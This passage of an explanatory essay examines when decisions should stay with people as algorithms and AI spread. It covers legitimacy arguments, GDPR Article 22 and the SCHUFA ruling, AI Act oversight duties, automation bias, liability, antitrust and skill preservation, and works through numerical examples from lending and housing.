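Some philosophers judge the legitimacy of a decision process by its results and others by its procedure. Danaher thinks both matter. A court judged only by its results could legitimately treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, while one judged only by its procedure could keep reaching terrible verdicts as long as it treated everyone with respect. A process that makes fewer errors can therefore still be illegitimate. Danaher argues that people must be able to participate in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and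 understanding.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any free shelf. Very different products end up side by side, so workers can't find anything without the software. They know the system saves space and time, but nobody could follow how it works in detail. He thinks this level of understanding isn't enough when a government uses an algorithm to pick out tax evaders, because citizens should be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses. Trade secrets and officials' fears that people will game the system stand in the way. Many programs also learn their own rules from data, and engineers build them on top of other software that no single person understands.

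Huq replies that human minds are opaque too. Nobody can look inside a judge's head, and governments make many decisions without giving reasons. So Danaher's argument counts against systems that people can't understand, whether or not they are automated. If the agency used a published formula that citizens could check, and it made errors in 6% of the housing cases, openness would lead to 1,000 extra errors instead of 3,000.

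Human review doesn't satisfy Danaher either. Reviewers may be unable to follow the system, and if a few experts can, everyone else has to trust them. He also considers giving each citizen a personal AI to explain the official ones. Chatbots have made this far more practical, but as he points out, people would depend on whoever built the assistant.

### A right to a human decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In the United States, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely live under supervision in the community.

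Huq tests this kind of right against the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to support giving everyone in her position access to such a person.

But people whom the machine correctly refused can appeal too. Suppose it refuses 20,000 applicants, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 600 of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and a reviewer grants 80% of their appeals, that corrects 480 errors. Another 1,800 appeals come from people who don't qualify. Granting 15% of these would create 270 new errors, so appeals would still reduce the total, but granting 30% would create 540 and increase it. The other 1,400 wrongly refused applicants never appeal, and Huq expects wealth, education and social class to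 influence who does.

Except to correct a wrong figure, appeals are also pointless where the law leaves no room for judgment. If a benefit depends only on age and income, an applicant's other reasons can't change the decision. The baker's loan is different because the roadworks outside her shop are directly relevant to whether she will repay.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect privacy, equality and due process. Audits could then correct a fault for everyone, including the people who never complain. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* adds that the public's preference for human decisions may fade, and that people may come to demand machine ones. The experiments on decision rights found that people value control for its own sake, but Huq doubts that a wish for human contact alone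 can support a right.

Audits are weakened by the fact that the agency usually runs or pays for them. People who challenge decisions in their own cases have a strong reason to find the fault, and Australians who challenged their Robodebt bills exposed an error that officials had preferred to ignore. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. This would give Taylor a remedy without requiring a person to make every first decision.

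Legal scholars still disagree about the older right to a human decision. Shany (2023) examines whether it should be recognized as a new human right, which would require a moral claim, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that Article 22 has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity, and calls for other ways to foster human agency.

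### Keeping people as insurance

People's mistakes tend to be scattered, since 50 officials seldom misread the same rule in the same way, but a fault in a machine can affect every case at once. Suppose the housing agency's software usually errs in 5% of cases, but errs in 35% in a bad year, perhaps after a faulty update. If one year in ten is bad, the software averages 8,000 errors a year, the same as the staff. Bad years would have to be more frequent than that to justify leaving every decision with people.

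The agency could insure against bad years with fewer extra errors by having its staff decide only a random tenth of the cases. This would add 300 errors in a normal year, but it would keep the staff in practice and give the agency a sample to compare with the machine's decisions. If it allowed the agency to avoid half of the 30,000 extra errors in a bad year, it would be worthwhile as long as bad years came more often than about once in 50 years. The risk of a bad year therefore justifies keeping staff who can decide cases, but it rarely justifies having them decide every case.

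People can also make a failure worse. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. In a later documentary, a journalist said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

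Elish argues that blaming the operators misses much of the cause. The control room didn't show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. This defends the operators, but it doesn't fix the insurance argument for plants like theirs. A human backup is useful only if people can see what the machine is doing and know when to leave it alone, and both cost money in years when nothing goes wrong.

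### Different decisions, different reasons

These arguments apply with very different force to a credit limit, a prison sentence and the choice of a society's aims.

| Reason for human control | Credit limit | Prison sentence | A society's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice is a moral one | Weak for each customer | Strong for how much to punish | Strong |
| Someone must answer for it | The lender can answer for its software | A judge should give and defend the reasons | Voters need someone they can remove |
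| People must be able to question it | Disclosed factors and a way to correct errors | A hearing and an appeal | Public debate and elections |
| People are a backup | A sample of cases is enough | Courts need practised judges | People must stay able to change course |

The case for resisting automation is weak for credit limits. An error usually does little damage, the lender can correct it the next month, and setting a limit of $2,000 instead of $3,000 doesn't condemn the customer. If software sets limits more accurately, customers benefit. But if the baker's shop depends on a loan, she should at least have a chance to explain the roadworks to someone who can change the decision.

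A prison sentence combines several decisions. One is a prediction of whether the defendant is likely to reoffend, which a machine may make better than a judge. Another is the moral question of how much punishment the offence deserves. A third is the factual question of whether the defendant committed the offence, though statistics can answer it in the wrong way.

Huq explains this with a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that figure and someone who saw the screen at noon would both say it was blue then, and both are probably right. But only the person who looked would have believed otherwise if the screen had been red. A court that convicted people because most people like them were guilty would be like the person who never looked. Such convictions also couldn't deter crime, because staying innocent wouldn't protect anyone from them. But a machine could examine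 evidence about the individual defendant, so this argument supports better evidence and not necessarily a human judge.

When a society chooses its aims, nobody can calculate a figure like the 3,000 extra errors. The housing agency can count its mistakes only because a legislature has already decided who should get help. A machine could predict that a lower income limit would save $2 billion and leave 40,000 families without aid, but no record of past cases shows whether legislators should accept that.

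Someone who believes in moral truth could reply that there are right answers here too, and that an AI might become better than voters at finding them. The philosopher David Estlund examined the same argument about human experts, and Danaher borrows its structure. If some outcomes are truly better, and some people are better at recognising them, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund rejects that conclusion because people who hold power over others must be able to justify it with reasons those others can understand and accept. An AI with excellent moral judgment would have to meet the same condition, and people would have to remain able to reject its reasons.

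## What would effective resistance require?

Suppose a legislature wants loan officers to judge cases like the baker's, not just sign for them. It can order every bank to employ loan officers, but the officers may approve whatever the software recommends. Banks may also save money at applicants' expense or lose business to lenders the law doesn't cover. After ten years, nobody may remember how to assess a loan. These problems need different remedies, some with much better evidence than others.

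### Who decides when a bank buys a score?

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid it by adding a person. Two companies can also split the work, with one computing a score and the other applying it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such a split in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores.

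The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes how a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions. If the court had accepted this, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't computed.

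The court held, in a ruling quoted by the National Law Review, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) reports that the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

The ruling's test is who has real authority, so a lender can't easily satisfy it with a signature. But the test is hard to apply. Verfassungsblog points out that the same score may be a decision at one bank and one of several factors at another, and that SCHUFA would have to know which before it processes the data. As with Claude Code's permission requests, a high rate of agreement doesn't settle who has real authority.

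The ruling also does not ban automated lending. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) leaves the German court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. Article 22 also permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the applicant has explicitly agreed to. In those cases, the applicant can give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The baker could use these rights to describe the roadworks, but she would gain nothing if the person reviewing her case only read the score again.

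The text of Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could make it. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, a compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the states' agreed position on the wider package in October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

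### The overseer in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead allows machines to make or shape important decisions but requires that people be able to oversee the machines. Under *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness.

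Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments left Article 14's wording unchanged but weakened a related duty. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

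The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new copies of the same model. A bank could therefore buy lending software in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and Article 14 would not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

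Companies also lack detailed instructions. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, and it requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this duty falls on the company that supplies the system, while much of the bias arises where people use it. The supplier can change the screen, but the bank decides whether an officer gets ten files a day or a hundred. The Act separately requires the bank to choose competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that suppliers will think it enough to warn overseers about the bias, and a warning on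 the screen is unlikely to help an officer who has a hundred files to get through in a day.

They also doubt that regulators could prove a breach. To show that bias affected one decision, a regulator would have to know what an unbiased officer would have decided. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has said who the overseer is or how authorities will enforce the duty. McClune cites a report that several contractors whom OpenAI paid to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

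Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches half of the false matches and they err independently, together they catch 75%. They catch fewer if the same lookalikes fool both of them. The Act lets governments waive the rule for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do the most harm in those areas.

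### Doctors and insurers in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review claims but specifies the work a person must do. Only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on medical grounds, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its conclusions only on group data, and state regulators can inspect it.

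The doctors at Cigna who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal could not have done this. The law also uses doctors' time sensibly, because software can still approve a claim by itself and doctors have to study only the cases where an insurer wants to withhold something.

But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and lets the doctor see the software's conclusion first. It also leaves out many patients, because federal law prevents states from regulating the health plans that large employers fund themselves. There is no good evidence yet that the law has changed how carefully doctors review refusals. Records of how long doctors spend on each review and how often outside reviewers overturn refusals would help show whether it has.

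### Getting people to check

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green found that they rely on people to do things that research suggests people can't do reliably, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that these policies can make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the employee who was supposed to catch its errors.

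Green would make an agency justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Robodebt might have failed such a test, since the proposal that went to the Australian Cabinet didn't mention income averaging. But the officials who left that out might have misled the public too, so somebody independent has to check the evidence.

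Canada has a milder version. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete and publish an impact assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Departments answer the questions themselves, so the assessment's accuracy depends on their candour. The number of bad systems such rules prevent is hard to measure, because a department that expects a system to fail may never submit it. Prior justification can also delay good systems. In the housing example, some of the 6,000 people whom better software would have helped would have to wait.

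Green's demand for evidence is practical, because researchers can measure how well people check. An agency could plant known errors among real cases, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch half of 30 planted errors, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, which is imprecise but enough to tell them from people who catch 14%. The agency has to keep reviewers from recognising the planted cases and remove the errors before they affect anyone.

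Some designs also help people check an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ways of presenting that advice to 199 people. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. They also liked those designs least, so an employer who chose the system staff preferred would probably see them follow wrong advice more often.

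Practice can counter the tendency to miss rare things. Wolfe and colleagues had shown that volunteers overlook tools that seldom appear in images of luggage. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), they reported that short bursts of training with common targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers keep performing better when targets became rare again. These were laboratory tasks with simple right answers, so it is much less certain whether the method would help an officer notice roadworks.

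### Making firms pay for their errors

Better-designed reviews cost money, and a firm has little reason to pay if other people suffer from its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues call the unverified use of AI "privately rational" for this reason. They want liability rules that make firms bear the rare, large losses they cause, so that careless firms can't outcompete careful ones.

Liability changes the loss in the reviewer threshold. Let $L_f$ be the firm's own loss from an error, $D$ the harm to outsiders, and $\pi$ the share of that harm for which the firm actually has to pay. The firm then acts as if each error costs

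$$L = L_f + \pi D.$$

With the earlier figures, a $5 review catches half of the errors, and each error costs the firm $1,000 and outsiders $4,000.

| Share of outsiders' harm that the firm pays | Firm's loss per error | Error rate above which the firm keeps the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | 1% |
| 5% | $1,200 | 0.83% |
| 25% | $2,000 | 0.5% |
| 100% | $5,000 | 0.2% |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the firm will keep the reviewer only if it has to pay for at least a quarter of the harm. Many firms would pay for far less. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and someone who never learns why a bank refused a loan is unlikely to sue. Courts could make up for this by multiplying damages. If one victim in 20 recovers anything, awarding 20 times the harm would give the firm the right incentive, though that victim would receive a windfall and the other 19 nothing. A regulator could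 instead audit a sample of decisions, estimate the firm's total errors from it, and charge the firm for them.

A liable firm might buy better software or withdraw from risky cases instead of hiring people. If its software errs in 0.5% of cases and its reviewers wrongly override 1% of correct decisions, the firm would still drop the reviewers even when it pays for all the harm, because they would introduce more errors than they could correct. Liability therefore protects people from careless automation but preserves human judgment only where it reduces losses.

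Small firms are another difficulty because a company with $10 million can't pay for a $100 million disaster, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $90 million. Compulsory insurance would help if premiums reflected the risk. If 0.5% of cases contain an error and each error costs $5,000, the expected loss is $25 per case. A reviewer who catches half of the errors saves the insurer $12.50 per case, so the insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for the $5 review. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to build a business on selling AI work with a guarantee of the result.

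Insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and they prefer risks that don't all go wrong together. A fault in a widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of clients on the same day. In 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. A law that makes insurance compulsory would in effect ban any use of AI that no insurer will cover.

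Evidence from other fields suggests that liability can prevent harm but may also encourage useless checks. American employers have to insure their workers against injury, and large employers pay more if their accident record is bad. Moore and Viscusi, in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989), estimated that deaths at work would have been at least a fifth more common without this system. The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty cannot sue. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Apparently, the threat of a lawsuit had led doctors to order care that did little except protect them in court. A liable bank might similarly pay officers to fill in forms that show diligence.

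### Competition between firms

If a bank keeps human reviewers as a matter of conscience and loses customers to cheaper rivals that don't use them, software alone decides more cases, so the bank's choice doesn't protect applicants. A law requiring reviewers at every bank removes the rivals' advantage, at a cost of about $2.50 a case in the earlier example.

The law has to make cheating unprofitable. A bank with 100,000 cases a year saves $250,000 by dropping its reviewers. If inspectors would catch it one year in ten, the fine has to exceed $2.5 million. The AI Act's maximum is high enough, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company. Catching cheats is harder, because a bank can keep its reviewers and raise their quota. Lenders outside the law's reach would also keep their advantage. Common rules have worked best where authorities can easily see a breach, such as an airliner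 leaving with one pilot.

Firms that agree on a rule without waiting for a legislature risk violating competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that only Congress could make such an exception to competition law. A court might treat banks the same way if they agreed to keep reviewers and raise fees.

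AI companies already face such a claim. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

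The suit's claims are allegations, and they concern the pace of development rather than who makes decisions. The suit still shows the risk companies take when they call for restraint together. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies, for example, that they may share accident reports but may not agree on when to release a product. A legislature is the safer route for a rule that raises everyone's costs, and American law generally protects companies that lobby together for such a rule.

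### Agreements between states

No national law binds a foreign army or a foreign AI laboratory. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact, which is so far one government's proposal, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

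Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China, in its account of the talks, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American position comes from remarks by Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement.

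Two years earlier, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' written accounts of their meeting. That commitment is more specific than "guardrails", but it has no inspections or penalties either.

The main obstacle to anything stronger is the difficulty of inspection. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Inspectors can count missiles, but an inspector who finds an officer at a screen can't tell whether the officer weighs the machine's recommendation or approves it within seconds. No government is likely to let a rival observe its officers during a war, either. The Manchester Compact would also cover disclosure of incidents and independent checks, which may be easier to verify.

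A country can keep people in charge of its courts or pensions without a treaty. It needs one mainly for weapons and AI research, where each country fears others will pull ahead.

### Keeping people able to decide

A right to a human decision is worth little once nobody can make the decision well. To preserve that ability, firms have to pay for practice they don't currently need, and a bank that trains its officers may lose them to competitors that haven't spent money on training.

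Governments already pay for such training in medicine. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, has helped pay for hospitals' junior doctors since the 1960s. A general levy on employers is less reliable. Britain introduced one in 2017 and let large employers recover the money by spending it on apprenticeships. The number of people starting apprenticeships fell by about a quarter in the first full year, and some employers used the money to train managers they already had. A government that wants junior loan officers should therefore pay for junior posts in which people decide real cases, rather than for training in general.

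Simulated practice could replace some of the easy cases that software takes away. *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour and colleagues, 2002) reports a trial that randomly assigned 16 surgical trainees to train with or without a simulator before they removed a gallbladder. Those who trained without it were five times as likely to injure the gallbladder or burn nearby tissue. The study was small and tested a mainly manual skill. A lending simulator would also contain only the circumstances its designers thought of, and if a bank built one from its own records, it would leave out circumstances those records don't include, such as the roadworks.

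Some organisations have restored skills they had abandoned. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, nearly two decades after dropping them, because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. It could do so because textbooks and a few experienced navigators remained. Companies that dismissed staff to pay for AI may also want them back. McClune cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the workers they replaced with AI. After a generation, those workers will no longer be available to rehire.

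A firm could count lost knowledge before it automates a job. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a procedure for doing so at the Santander bank's AI laboratory. One of its scores estimates how much knowledge a firm would lose:

$$0.4(1-\kappa) + 0.3\,I + 0.3\,C.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how far people could write down what the job requires, $I$ how hard it would be to get the knowledge back, and $C$ how critical it is, each from 0 to 1. A firm keeps the job with people if the score is at least 0.7. Suppose a loan officer's job has a $\kappa$ of 0.25, an $I$ of 0.8 and a $C$ of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.72, so the officer stays. If she then documents how she assesses difficult files and $\kappa$ rises to 0.5, the score falls to 0.62 and her job loses its protection, which is another instance of the codifier's curse.

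In the laboratory's own example, a loan-approval job with no manual fallback gets 0.61 on a separate score for lost resilience, which is too low to protect it. A similar job in Britain gets 0.85 for regulatory exposure because the law requires a human, so the procedure keeps a person to supervise the software. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the weights by consensus within the laboratory and applied the procedure only to simplified job descriptions, so there is no evidence that it leads to better decisions.

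Their procedure also warns a firm when software performs at least 80% of a process, measured by time, unless regulators require a person at some step. That exception is a weakness, because an officer who approves everything would switch off the warning without preserving any ability to take over from the software.

Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. A rule might require at least one human in any group with enough votes to settle a decision. On the five-seat lending committee, this would allow two AIs but not three. Requiring at least two humans in every winning group would allow only one AI, since two AIs could win with the help of a single human. These limits are easy to state and audit, but they apply only to who holds the seats, so a human member who always followed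 the software's recommendation would still satisfy them.

Moon and Boudreaux therefore also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A bank could do this by switching off its lending software for a day without notice. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a week and each takes an officer four hours. It would need 100 officers working 40-hour weeks to replace the software. With ten, it could handle a tenth of the applications, and it should decide in advance which ones. The drill should include unusual files, because the airline pilots in the simulator study kept their manual skill better than their ability to work out what was going wrong. Such drills directly measure the staff's ability to take over, but only if managers can't warn them or bring in extra people for the day.

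### What protection costs

All of this takes time, and delays grow much faster than workloads. Suppose an officer can review $\mu$ files an hour and $\lambda$ arrive. If files arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard model of queues gives the average time from arrival to decision as

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

A bank officer who can review 12 files an hour and receives 10 returns a decision in half an hour on average. If the officer receives 11.5 files an hour, the average rises to two hours, although the workload has risen by only 15%. At 12, the queue grows without limit, and the bank has to hire another officer or the officer has to start skimming. A law that requires human review has to specify which of these should happen, because a manager under pressure will usually prefer skimming.

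Human review also adds errors when people are less accurate than the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's concern with automation bias may amount to a choice to tolerate some human error so that people keep power over decisions. They add that suppliers may respond by encouraging overseers to override the machine too often. Legislators who make that choice should publish an estimate of the extra errors and say who will suffer from them.

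Reserving every decision for people would leave them too little time to judge each one. An officer who works a 40-hour week can spend 24 minutes on each of 100 files, but only 30 seconds on each of 4,800. The strongest candidates for human judgment are decisions that nobody can undo, such as a prison sentence, and choices about what a society should aim for. The next strongest are cases where people know facts the machine lacks and can show that they use them well. Routine decisions that an agency can quickly correct need audits and a working appeals process more than a person making the first decision.

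On that basis, a bank could let its software approve loans but let anyone it refuses explain their circumstances to an officer with the power to lend. Suppose the software refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 500 of those refused ask for an officer. At $200 each, the reviews would cost $100,000, or $10 per application. The bank would recover that cost if the officers found 50 borrowers like the baker who repaid their loans, at a profit of $2,000 each. But each default on a loan the officers approved would cost the bank $8,000, the profit on four good loans.
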